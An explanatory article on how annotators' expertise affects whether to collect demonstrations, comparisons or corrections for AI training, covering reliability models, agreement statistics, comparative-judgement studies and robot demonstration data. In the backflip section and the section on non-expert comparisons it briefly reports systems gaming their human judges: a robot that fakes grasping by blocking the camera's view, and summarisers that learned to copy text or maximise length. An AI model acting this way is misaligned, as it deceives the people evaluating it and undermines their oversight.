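# How Annotator Expertise Changes Whether to Ask People to Demonstrate, Compare or Correct

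## What are demonstrations, comparisons and corrections, and who counts as an expert?

Developers train AI systems, especially chatbots, partly on feedback from people called annotators. This feedback takes a few standard forms. In a demonstration, a person performs the task, and the result, such as a written answer, a program or a guided movement of a robot arm, becomes training data. In a comparison, a person says which of two outputs is better. In a correction, a person changes a system's output until it is acceptable. These jobs require different abilities, so someone who is bad at one may be good enough at another. A developer with a fixed budget and annotators of mixed ability therefore has to decide whom to ask for what.

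Suppose a patient who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure asks a health chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for her back pain. The chatbot drafts two replies. Draft A is warm and says that ibuprofen is fine for a few days with food. Draft B is stiffer and says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, together with lisinopril, strain the kidneys, so she should try paracetamol first and ask a pharmacist if that fails. Draft B is the better answer, but many people would rather receive Draft A.

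### What a system learns from each form

For a demonstration, the annotator ignores both drafts and writes a new reply. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give that reply to that question. The chatbot learns to imitate everything in the reply, including any wrong dose. It also learns one person's way of answering, although a medical question usually has several good answers. For that reason, *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of real online consultations in China, grades chatbots against a rubric, a list of criteria scored one by one, rather than by how closely they match the original physician's reply. It used that reply only to draft the rubric, and physicians then revised or removed the criteria that were too specific to it.

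For a comparison, the annotator reads drafts A and B and picks one. The picks usually train a reward model, which takes an output and returns a score. Training pushes the scores of the picked outputs above those of the rejected ones, and the chatbot then trains on the scores. The developer learns little from any one pick, because the annotator would have had to choose even if both drafts had recommended ibuprofen. Meta's Llama 3 team learned somewhat more from each pair by having annotators also grade the strength of their preference on four levels, and it trained only on pairs in the upper two, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

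For a correction, the annotator edits draft A, removing the line about a few days with food and adding the kidney warning. (Only highlighting the bad line is marking, which is a smaller job.) Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that an edit provides three signals. The edited reply is something to imitate, the edited reply paired with the original is a comparison, and the amount of editing is something the system can learn to reduce. These signals are not equally safe to use. A hurried doctor may delete the dangerous line and leave a vague reply, which is a poor demonstration but still better than the original, so the comparison is still correct. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a combined procedure in which annotators pick the better answer and then improve it, which gives a ranking of edited over chosen over rejected.

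Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every form of feedback as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the options are the two drafts on the screen. In a demonstration, they are all the replies the annotator could have written, and she chooses the one she writes. An edit can be read as a choice from everything she could have turned draft A into or, more modestly, as a choice of the new version over the old. This shared framing is useful in practice. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, train reward models even on demonstrations, by pairing each one with random behaviour and labelling the demonstration as the winner.

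The weak point, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody observes the set of replies a demonstrator chose from. A layperson who doesn't know that lisinopril and ibuprofen interact badly will leave out a warning because it never occurs to her. A trainer who assumes she considered the warning and rejected it will infer the wrong reward.

### Field knowledge, task skill and guideline training

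Answering the patient well takes knowledge of drugs and the ability to write a short, clear reply to a worried person. Many pharmacologists lack the second skill. For the reply to be useful as training data, the annotator also has to know the developer's guidelines, which medical school does not cover, such as whether the chatbot may name a dose or whether a warm reply with a small omission should rank above a complete one that reads like a package leaflet.

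A domain expert is someone with professional training or long practice in the field, such as a physician, lawyer or software engineer. A trained generalist is a paid annotator who has learned the guidelines but has no professional training in the field. A novice has neither knowledge of the field nor training in the guidelines. None of these labels guarantees skill at the task itself. For example, a radiologist is a domain expert in medicine but may never have answered a patient's message.

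Developers sometimes test these abilities separately. *Llama 2* (2023) describes four tests for candidate annotators. The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. The second mixed sensitive topics, ranking and a little writing, and candidates had to agree with the team's criteria 80% of the time. In the third, candidates graded and ranked answers across 31 questions and had to match the team's preferences on more than 26. In the fourth, they wrote replies to at least 6 of 18 prompts and needed an average score above 4. Someone who judged answers well but wrote badly could therefore pass the ranking test and fail the writing test. None of the tests covered a professional field, so the people who passed were trained generalists.

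Projects that recruit by profession set different requirements for experts. *ExpertQA* (2023), a collection of questions from specialists in many fields, required formal education in the field and at least three years of work in it. *Xpertbench* (2026), a test of AI systems on professional tasks, recruited researchers and experienced practitioners, and also required each to take an exam in the field and complete a trial annotation, which a senior annotator reviewed. Other researchers use "expert" much more loosely. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which compares experts, students, crowdworkers and language models at labelling opinions in text, the expert was a PhD student with earlier experience of the same kind of labelling. Such an expert is skilled at the labelling task, but their results may not carry over to physicians.

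Readers often cannot tell which abilities the annotators had. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers at the main language-technology conferences. The papers reported the annotators' expertise for 86.5% of tasks but their training for only 18.7%. An earlier audit, *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), found training reported in 18% of cases, and only one publication mentioned training its experts. Some training probably happened but went unreported, as both audits acknowledge. Still, when a study finds that experts label no better than generalists, this may be because nobody taught the experts the labelling scheme.

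### A number for reliability

The standard model of a comparison treats the annotator as someone who tends to pick the better option but makes mistakes, more of them when the options are close. Write r(A) and r(B) for how good the two drafts really are. Then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here β is the annotator's reliability parameter. At zero she is guessing, and as it grows she comes closer to picking the better draft every time. If she picks the better draft with probability p when the two differ by 1, her β is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). An accuracy of 65% on such pairs gives a β of about 0.62, and 90% gives about 2.2.

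| β | Correct picks, gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.62 | 58% | 65% | 78% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 2.2 | 75% | 90% | 99% |

The formula depends only on the product of β and the gap, so an annotator's choices alone can't show whether they were careless with easy pairs or careful with hard ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward, meaning questions for which the developer already knows the scores. The usual model avoids this problem by setting β to 1 for everyone.

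The same formula covers demonstrations if the denominator runs over every reply the annotator might have written. It then implies that demonstrating is hard even for a reliable person. Someone with a β of 2.2 picks the better of two drafts 90% of the time if it is worth 1 more than the other. If she has a hundred possible replies, and one is worth 1 more than each of the rest, she writes the best one only about 8% of the time. But when she does write it, she has chosen it over ninety-nine others, which is much stronger evidence than a choice between two drafts. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found this trade-off in simulated navigation tasks: demonstrations were the most informative when β was high, and comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when it was low.

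That simulation gave the simulated person the same β for every form, but a real person's β may differ between forms. In a study with seven participants, Ghosal and colleagues collected five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known goals. The participants compared almost perfectly but demonstrated much less well, and a β fitted to their demonstrations led to better learned rewards than the default of 1. The researchers had deliberately made the demonstration controls slippery, so the study shows that β can differ by form, but not how much it differs for a doctor writing to a patient.

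β can also differ by topic. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) defines it as a function of both the person and the question, so a cardiologist might have a high β for the lisinopril question and a middling one for a rash. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which presents software for collecting several kinds of feedback, instead proposes a β that is a weighted sum of separate terms for feedback type, task and stage of training. A sum is probably too simple, because if a person's skill were added as another term, switching from comparing to demonstrating would lower a novice's β by exactly as much as a physician's, and whether it does is disputed.

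### Noise, bias and agreement

The formula describes noise, meaning independent errors that cancel out over many labels. If five annotators who are each right 65% of the time vote, the majority is right about 76% of the time, and with eleven it is right about 85% of the time. Bias is error that annotators share, so adding more of the same annotators doesn't remove it. If laypeople tend to prefer draft A because it is friendly and says yes, a majority of a hundred laypeople is more likely to choose it than a majority of five.

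β handles bias badly. In the formula a wide gap in quality makes mistakes rare, but a layperson who does not know about the drug clash will get the pair wrong however dangerous draft A is. If most laypeople pick A, their accuracy is under 50%, which no β of zero or above can produce. One common patch, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces to Christiano and colleagues in 2017, has the model annotator answer at random one time in ten. That limits accuracy to 95% on even the easiest pairs and still treats every error as random. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with systematic biases, fitting β helped if the bias was short-sightedness and did not help if it was undue optimism.

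Developers seldom know the right label, so they measure agreement between annotators. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two people give the same label, but this can be high just because one label dominates. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of two people who sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information and agree on 70. One of them used "statement" 30 times and the other 40 times, so by chance alone they would agree on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 54%. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. If both annotators label 95% of items as statements, chance agreement is 90.5%, so agreeing on 90% is worse than chance.

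Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it can handle several annotators, missing labels and ordered scales. For numerical scores, researchers use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or random error. James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus* that some versions of the ICC describe a single rater and others the average of several. The average of ten raters can be very reliable even when no single rater is, so an ICC is hard to interpret without knowing which version it is.

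None of these statistics measures validity, which is whether labels track real quality. Artstein and Poesio warn that agreement cannot ensure validity, since two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Ten laypeople who all pick draft A agree perfectly, even if draft B is better. James adds that tight deadlines can raise agreement for the wrong reasons and that a homogeneous group of experts can agree on a shared bias. Having annotators label the same items again later helps a little. *Consistency is Key* (2023) sorts data by whether annotators agree with each other and whether each agrees with their own earlier labels. It counts data that pass both checks as good, but the ten laypeople would probably pass both even if they had picked the worse draft.

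In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) tested how labeling mistakes affect a system that learns from the labels. They generated 3,000 items with known correct labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human mistakes, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. They then tested it on the rest, against both the corrupted labels and the true ones. When the mistakes were random, the network largely ignored them and scored higher against the true labels. When the simulated annotators overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy could be higher than its real accuracy. Where the true pattern in the data was weak, this happened even at a kappa above 0.8, which the field often takes as a guarantee of quality. Misread guidelines produce the same kind of systematic mistake, as when two annotators in *Annotation Quality in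 Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* misunderstood the instructions and attached a sentiment to every category.

### The question

Which form of feedback gives the most usable training signal, given who is available and what they cost? A usable signal moves the system towards outputs that are really better, so agreement between annotators does not settle whether a label is usable. The choice also has to account for the resources each form requires, which formal work often omits. Ghosal and colleagues, for example, let their system choose which form to request but left out the time and mental effort each one takes.

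The question has become narrower as language models take over simple labelling. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) argues for concentrating limited expert effort on difficult cases and collecting it in forms that models can use well. For the patient on lisinopril, a developer could pay a physician to write a reply or repair draft A, or spend the same money on several generalists who choose between drafts A and B. The generalists are good value if their mistakes about drug interactions are random, but if they tend to make the same mistake, hiring more of them makes the wrong answer look more certain.

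## Can people judge work they could not produce themselves?

Paying generalists to choose between two drafts makes sense only if they can recognize the better one even when they could not have written it. Chatbot training depends heavily on this ability. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers cannot write down precisely what people want from a model's answers, so they train on people's preferences instead.

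### Why comparing should be easier than doing

An annotator writing a reply has to find a good one among all those she could write, while an annotator comparing replies only has to rank two. This is why even the reliable annotator in the previous section seldom wrote the best of her hundred possible replies, and a patient's message has far more than a hundred. Writing also takes the skill to put knowledge into clear prose, and demonstrating a movement takes the physical control to carry it out.

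Comparing also takes less knowledge than writing. To write a good reply, an annotator must think of every fact that matters, but to compare two drafts she needs only the facts on which they differ, and sometimes the drafts supply them. If one draft mentions a danger to the kidneys, for example, a layperson who would never have thought of it at least considers it. How much this helps depends on the drafts' accuracy, because she might consider an invented danger in the same way.

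Finally, comparing two drafts does not require a fixed standard. An annotator who scores drafts out of ten has to decide what a seven means and stick to it. If she is strict and takes one point off every draft, her choice between the two doesn't change.

### The backflip

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a training method around these advantages in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Researchers had trained systems on comparisons before, but on much simpler problems. Christiano's team wanted a method that non-experts could use, for tasks where people "can only recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it", such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, notes that people also struggle to say whether a single movement by such a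 robot is good, so it is more natural to ask them which of several stretches of behaviour they prefer.

A person can train a robot to do a backflip without working out how to do one. The robot starts by moving at random. The person watches two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or says she can't compare them. The robot trains on a reward model fitted to her choices, and she then compares clips of its newer attempts. At each stage she only has to see which of two clumsy attempts is closer to a backflip.

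After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper could do repeated backflips and land upright each time. According to OpenAI's post about the same work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring formula for the backflip by hand, and the robot trained on that formula flipped less elegantly.

The researchers gave the backflip comparisons themselves, however. They could hardly have steered Hopper through a flip, so the experiment shows that people can teach something they cannot demonstrate, but not that novices can. The evidence on novices comes from the standard tasks in the same paper, such as making simulated robots walk. Contractors who knew neither the simulations nor the algorithm read a description of one or two sentences and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of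 clips. They taught six of the eight robot tasks, and one of the researchers gave the comparisons for the other two because time was short. The contractors' comparisons were between half as efficient and fully as efficient as error-free ones computed from the task's true score. On one task they did better, apparently because the instructions told them to favour a robot that was standing upright.

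These contractors were novices in robotics, but they had seen things walk and fall over all their lives. They did worse when the clips were hard to interpret. In the video game Qbert, for example, the system trained on their comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

OpenAI also describes a case in which a person saw a robot's behaviour but misread it. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The person already knew what grasping was, so they needed a clearer view rather than more expertise.

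### The case that judging takes the same knowledge

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argue that in many fields people need the same skills to do something well and to recognise when it is done well. For example, you need the same rules to write a grammatical sentence and to spot an ungrammatical one. If so, a layperson who cannot write a safe answer about ibuprofen will also have trouble choosing one.

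In one study, 84 Cornell undergraduates took a 20-question grammar test. Some weeks later, those who had scored in the bottom and top quarters came back, and each graded the tests of five other students. The strong students' grades had an average correlation of .66 with the true scores, compared with .37 for the weak students' grades. The weak students misjudged each test by about 3.5 questions on average, and the strong students by about 1.8.

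In another study, teaching the weakest students to solve logic puzzles also made them better at judging their own answers. The study gave 140 undergraduates ten puzzles, each showing four cards and a rule, and asked which cards they would turn over to check the rule. The bottom quarter solved 0.3 of the ten puzzles on average. Half of the students then spent about ten minutes reading a training packet on how to solve the puzzles, and everyone went back over their answers to say which were right. Students from the bottom quarter who had read the packet classified 9.3 of their ten answers correctly on average, against 3.5 for those who had not.

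Kruger and Dunning limit the claim to fields where doing something well is mostly a matter of knowing how. They point out that many basketball coaches understand the game thoroughly but cannot dunk. Art appraisers judge calligraphy they could not produce. The backflip belongs with these cases, because people can't demonstrate it without being able to control the robot. The question about lisinopril is more like grammar or logic, because a person has to know a particular fact to see what is wrong with draft A.

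Their experiments also leave open the possibility that people would do better at comparisons. The students in the grammar study estimated how many answers were correct on each test, but were not asked which of two tests was better. Even a correlation of .37 would mean ordering two tests correctly about 62% of the time if scores follow a bell curve, compared with 73% for a correlation of .66.

Checking work can also take less knowledge than doing it, but it still takes some. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, a review that applies Kruger and Dunning's work to doctors, says that monitoring often takes the same knowledge as performing, or at least similar knowledge. One of its examples is students factoring quadratic equations. A student can check a proposed factorisation by multiplying out the brackets, which is easier than finding the factors, but she still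 needs some algebra.

Most later criticism of the paper concerns a different finding, that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, explain that pattern statistically, and *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* reports little sign of it in creative work. The most useful test for understanding annotators is by McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*. They gave 151 students and graduates visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one missing, and asked how confident they were in each answer. They measured skill on a separate set of puzzles, so that a run of bad luck could not make someone look both unskilled and overconfident.

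The overestimation turned out to be a statistical artefact. People are bad at guessing their overall score, so their guesses cluster around a middling or slightly flattering value, which is too high for those who did badly. The weaker participants were less confident than the stronger ones, but they were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, so the part of Kruger and Dunning's claim that matters for labelling held up. McIntosh and colleagues attribute this weakness to poorer information. They found no sign that weak performers were worse at using the information they had, which fits with how quickly the logic students improved.

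The puzzles also bear on the case for comparisons, though McIntosh and colleagues do not discuss this. Participants chose between two candidate answers to each puzzle, one right and one wrong, and the weakest participants scored barely above 50%. Having only two options did not help people who couldn't work out the rule, because without it a wrong shape looks no worse than a right one.

### Tests with students' work

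Education researchers have tested judges of different skill on the same material. In comparative judgement, assessors pick the better piece of work in each of many pairs. A statistical model then places all the work on a single scale, using essentially the formula that reward models use. In *Peer assessment without assessment criteria* (2014), Jones and Alcock applied this method to a calculus test that gave first-year mathematics students 15 minutes to explain the properties of an unusual function. Three groups judged 168 of the answers, choosing the answer in each pair that showed better conceptual understanding.

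The peers were 193 of the students on the course. The experts were 11 mathematics lecturers and 9 mathematics postgraduates. The novices were 9 social science postgraduates who had never studied calculus and could not have attempted the test. The peers saw a five-minute demonstration of the website and made about 20 comparisons each, while the experts and novices prepared for up to half an hour and made at least 100 each. To check how far the experts agreed, Jones and Alcock split them into two halves and correlated the scales that each half produced. The table gives these results alongside those of a later study of school pupils by Jones and Wheadon (2015), *Peer assessment using comparative and absolute judgement*. The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

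| Study | Judges and method | Correlation with experts | Pairs in the experts' order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Alcock | Other experts, comparing | .86 | 83% |
| Jones and Alcock | Peers, comparing | .77 | 78% |
| Jones and Alcock | Novices, comparing | .64 | 72% |
| Jones and Wheadon | Pupils, comparing | .85 | 82% |
| Jones and Wheadon | Pupils, scoring from 0 to 100 | .07 | 52% |

The peers came fairly close to the experts, although many of them probably could not have written a good answer. One student complained that at least half of the answers they had read called the function continuous everywhere, which is false, and worried that people who believed this would mark correct answers as wrong. That may have happened in some pairs, but the overall ranking was still fairly accurate. These figures describe scales pooled from over a thousand comparisons, and a single peer would have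 been less accurate.

The novices did better than Jones and Alcock had predicted, probably because good answers also tended to be long and neat. The size of the scanned file, a crude measure of how much a student had written, correlated at .45 with both the experts' and the novices' rankings. In interviews, novices justified their choices only by presentation. One preferred an answer for its clear diagrams but admitted to not really understanding the maths. An expert, by contrast, marked down an answer because it wrongly called the function continuous at every point.

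The novices also agreed with one another more than any other group did, with a scale reliability of .97, compared with .93 and .89 for the two halves of the experts. This measure can be too high when software chooses the pairs during the judging, as it did here, but a shared preference for long, tidy answers would also produce a high value. *The validity of comparative judgement* (Jones and Inglis, 2023) describes the non-experts' judgements in this study and a later one as unreliable, which is hard to reconcile with a reliability of .97. Its other conclusion, that the non-experts' scores correlated only modestly with the experts', is better supported.

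In the later study, *What do mathematicians mean by proof?* (Davies, Alcock and Jones, 2021), mathematicians compared 175 written explanations of what a proof is, some by undergraduates and some by other mathematicians. Non-experts also judged the explanations. According to Jones and Inglis, these non-experts were again postgraduates who had not studied mathematics since the age of 16. The explanations were in ordinary prose, so the non-experts could read every word, but they still did not judge like mathematicians.

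Jones and Wheadon isolated the effect of comparing. They randomly assigned 157 pupils aged 13 to 15, from three schools, either to compare pairs of answers to a question about fractions or to score single answers with a slider from 0 to 100. All the pupils judged the same 24 answers and had a slip of paper with the fractions in the correct order. The comparisons produced nearly the same ranking in each school, with correlations between schools from .82 to .93. The rankings from the scores differed, and two of the three correlations were negative.

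Differences in strictness can't be the whole explanation for this failure. Most pupils scored all or nearly all of the answers, so a strict pupil lowered every answer's score by about the same amount, and the average over 81 pupils should have been roughly right. More likely, pupils looking at one answer had little idea what a better one would contain, and a second answer showed them. Experts needed the second answer less. When an expert in mathematics education scored the same work with the slider, the scores correlated at .70 with a ranking made from other experts' comparisons.

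Novices may still be able to give useful scores in other conditions. Jones and Wheadon designed the slider condition as a bare contrast and do not recommend it for marking. They cite a study by Sadler and Good in which pupils graded biology tests using detailed criteria they had helped to write, and the pupils' grades correlated at .905 with the teacher's. A rubric can evidently supply some of the standard that a second answer supplies. The schools in Jones and Wheadon's study also left out their lowest-achieving mathematics classes because they feared the reading would be too hard.

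Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, doubt that psychology supports the method as well as its advocates suggest. Louis Thurstone, who worked out its mathematics in the 1920s, had people compare things they could take in almost at a glance, such as handwriting samples. A judge comparing two long essays may have to remember the first while reading the second, and may fall back on the private standard that comparing was supposed to make unnecessary. Kelly and colleagues also note that Donald Laming, the psychologist whom advocates most often cite for the view that all judgements are comparisons, added that these judgements are "little better than ordinal". Christiano's clips of one or two seconds are much more like Thurstone's materials than two drafts of medical advice are.

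Kelly and colleagues also cite a study of chemistry work in which pupils and teachers each produced a highly reliable ranking, with reliabilities of .893 and .874. The pupils rewarded recall of facts, while the teachers rewarded scientific explanation. A developer who had hired only the pupils would not have detected this difference from the reliability of their ranking. In their reply, Jones and Inglis agree that nobody should take the validity of comparisons for granted, but they consider the worry about non-experts overstated because peers' rankings consistently fall between those of novices and experts. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer who can hire the equivalent of peers.

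### When a non-expert's comparison is good enough

A non-expert can compare well when the quality of the output is visible, as when Hopper landed on its feet. Often only a substitute for quality is visible, such as the length of a calculus answer. In an exam the substitute may do little harm, because the students have already written their answers. It does more harm in training, because the system changes in response to whatever the judges reward. If a correlation of .64 rests on length, it will shrink once every answer is long. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the judges preferred summaries made of sentences copied from the source text, and the model learned to copy. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the judges tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models ended up writing the longest ones allowed. People still preferred those models'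 summaries to the human-written ones in the dataset, so the comparisons taught the models something beyond what the writers had demonstrated.

The gap in quality between the options also has to be large. With a β of 1, an annotator picks the better draft only about 52% of the time when the gap is 0.1. Kelly and colleagues similarly argue that an individual examiner probably cannot separate pieces of exam work that are only a few marks apart. Pooling many judges helps if their errors are independent. A chatbot in early training produces many pairs with wide gaps, but its drafts become more alike as it improves, so comparisons that a generalist could once handle may come to need an expert.

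Judges also need some minimum of field knowledge, because without it they can't see even a wide gap. Complete ignorance is the easiest kind to deal with. Kruger and Dunning observe that people don't overestimate their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an engine, because they have no idea where to begin. Such a person might well use a "can't compare" button like the one in the backflip experiment. People who know a little are riskier judges. McIntosh and colleagues acknowledge that someone who follows a mistaken rule can be wrong with high confidence. An example of such a rule is "ibuprofen is a mild painkiller that anyone can take".

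The calculus study gives some idea of the minimum knowledge a judge needs. The peers had attended lectures on limits, continuity and partial derivatives and had done some exercises, though not many on partial derivatives, and this was enough to bring them much of the way to the experts' ranking. The knowledge needed may also be narrow. An annotator choosing between drafts A and B needs to know that ibuprofen can be dangerous for someone taking lisinopril, but doesn't need a pharmacy degree. A developer can teach that fact in a few minutes, if someone who already knows it has noticed that the annotators need to be told.

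## How much does a demonstration depend on the demonstrator's skill?

A generalist who has learned that ibuprofen is risky with lisinopril can pick draft B, but she may still write a poor reply herself, and its flaws then go into the training data. Most measurements of how much such flaws matter come from robotics, where it is usually obvious whether a demonstration succeeded.

### How a poor demonstration does harm

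The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is imitation, which roboticists call behaviour cloning. The system learns to predict what the demonstrator did in each situation. Nothing in the training indicates whether she did well, so the system copies her pauses, detours and mistakes too. A robot's mistakes can also compound. If it copies a slightly clumsy grasp, it may end up in a position no demonstrator was ever in, with nothing to imitate.

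Inconsistency causes a different kind of harm, even when the demonstrators are skilled. Suppose one operator always steers a robot arm to the left of an obstacle and another always steers it to the right. A simple imitator that minimises its average error will learn to steer between the two routes, into the obstacle. More flexible models can represent both routes, but each route has only half the examples. In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (2022), researchers trained a robot on one proficient operator's demonstrations and then added other people's. The effect depended heavily on whose demonstrations they added, and one operator's almost doubled the robot's performance. The incompatible operators were those who did unexpected things in situations the robot had already learned to handle.

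### Experienced and inexperienced operators on the same tasks

The standard dataset for this question is robomimic, in which six people each recorded 50 demonstrations per task by controlling simulated robots. Two of them are graded "better" for proficiency, two "okay" and two "worse". In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), plain imitation of the worst pair gave success rates about 27 percentage points lower than imitation of the best pair on Can, a task that involves moving a can between bins, and about 35 points lower on Square, which involves placing a square nut on a rod. Adding the worst pair's demonstrations to other operators' data made most methods do worse, but an imitation method with a memory of its recent steps improved.

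Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, used the same data to calculate how many demonstrations from the inexperienced ("worse") pair it takes to match a given number from the experienced ("better") pair. Matching 40 demonstrations from the experienced pair took about 62 from the inexperienced pair on Square and about 75 on Can.

Much of the gap on Square came from speed. The inexperienced operators took nearly twice as long per demonstration, and robots trained on their demonstrations were also slow, often running past robomimic's limit of 25 seconds. With a limit of 100 seconds, 44 demonstrations from the inexperienced operators were enough to match the 40. A longer limit helped much less on Can, where matching the 40 still took about 64.

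Robots did worse learning from a mixture of the two pairs' demonstrations than from either pair's alone. With 100 demonstrations and the longer limit on Square, they succeeded 57% of the time when they learned only from the experienced pair, 52% when they learned only from the inexperienced pair, and 47% when they learned from an equal mixture. With 40 demonstrations, robots also did better learning from one of the experienced operators than from both. Guo and colleagues think their results fit an explanation from earlier work, that people who move at different speeds give a robot conflicting actions for the same situation. They tested only four operators on two simulated tasks, and the harm from mixing varied with which operators they paired.

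Weak demonstrations still helped. Adding 40 from the inexperienced pair to 40 from the experienced pair helped about as much as adding 18 more from the experienced pair would have. But the weak demonstrations were expensive for the benefit they gave, because they took so long to record. With the 25-second limit, building the Square dataset from the inexperienced pair would save money only if their hourly pay were less than about a third of the experienced pair's.

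### What novices find hard

*What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi et al., 2026) compared 18 novices with four people who had research or competition experience with robots, one of whom was an author. Each participant steered a simulated robot hand by moving their own hand in front of a tracker. After at least ten minutes of practice and 20 successes, each tried 100 times to put a mug in a box.

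The experts and six of the novices saw an ordinary picture of the robot hand. The other twelve novices saw only dots at the fingertips and joints. For six of them, all the dots on the fingers were highlighted, and for the other six, only those on the thumb and index finger. The researchers discarded every failed attempt and trained robots on 100 successful demonstrations from each group. Some robots perceived the scene through a depth camera and others through the positions of the dots and the mug. The last two columns show how often the robots succeeded within 20 seconds.

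| Demonstrators and display | Successful attempts | Robot with depth camera | Robot with dot positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, ordinary hand | 53% | 48% | 56% |
| Novices, all dots highlighted | 59% | 54% | 54% |
| Novices, thumb and index finger highlighted | 74% | 46% | 57% |
| Experts, ordinary hand | 90% | 62% | 70% |

Novices' demonstrations were worse training data than experts', even with the failures removed. With the same display and the same number of successful demonstrations, robots that learned from novices were about 14 points behind those that learned from experts. The novices' successes took longer paths and varied more between attempts. A higher success rate while demonstrating also did not guarantee better training data. The thumb-and-finger display gave novices the most successes, but for robots with the depth camera it produced the weakest data of the three displays.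 With only six novices per display, the order of the three could easily change in a larger study. The gap between novices and experts is more reliable because it appears for every display and both kinds of robot.

Some movements are too fast for most people to demonstrate. Mészáros, Franzese and Kober (2022), in *Learning to Pick at Non-Zero-Velocity from Interactive Demonstrations*, asked ten non-experts to teach a robot arm to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere in four seconds or less, without stopping at the object. When told to guide the arm quickly by hand, the fastest participant took 3.9 seconds and most took more than five. In another trial, they guided it at a comfortable speed, which took 13 seconds on average, and then sped the robot up with a gamepad as it repeated the movement. All ten taught the task this way, nine met the target, and the average time was 3.4 seconds.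 Participants knew what a fast pick looked like and could steer the robot towards it, even though most couldn't demonstrate one.

A person can also do the task well in a way that the robot can't reproduce. In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara, 2026), 15 participants used a handheld gripper to move a thin peg from one vial to another around an obstacle. Their natural movements often left the space the robot could work in, and robots trained on them failed all 150 attempts. The researchers then made the handle vibrate for some participants whenever the robot would struggle to follow, and showed them a colour-coded picture of each movement afterwards. Robots trained on those demonstrations succeeded in 90% of attempts.

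The feedback probably accounts for only part of the improvement. Everyone demonstrated without it first, so they had already practiced by the time they received it, and the robots in the feedback condition used a learning method that ignored movements they couldn't make. But the complete failure without feedback shows that being good at a task is not enough to demonstrate it well. The demonstrator also has to know something about the learner, much as a physician writing for a chatbot has to know the developer's guidelines.

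### Teaching people to demonstrate

Some of the missing skill is quick to teach. In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024) ran two experiments, one with a simulated robot arm and the other with a physical arm, each with 32 people who had no background in robotics. Participants saw the arm's position on a screen and used an arrow to show how it should move to reach a target. The robot fitted a simple controller to these arrows. The researchers had chosen the correct controller in advance, so they could measure the learned controller's error exactly.

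One group then did eight rounds in which the correct arrow appeared next to their own after each answer. By the last round their error was 69% lower than at the start in simulation and 88% lower on the physical arm. The paper's headline improvement of 79% is the average of these two figures, both measured while people still had the guidance. In simulation, once the guidance was gone, their error on new positions was 51% below its starting level. Their error on a second skill, which they had not trained on, also fell by 50% in simulation and 77% on the physical arm.

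After every round, the control group saw the robot perform what it had learned, but they were not shown correct arrows. In simulation they did not improve. They could see that the robot was failing but did not work out why, and most kept changing the direction of their arrows without ever adjusting the length. Practice alone may therefore do little for novices, even when they see the results.

This kind of training requires somebody to already know the right answer, and a developer who knew it for the real task would not need demonstrations. The case for the method therefore rests on the second skill. Both skills were simple movements towards a target, so it is hard to say how far the benefit would extend to other tasks.

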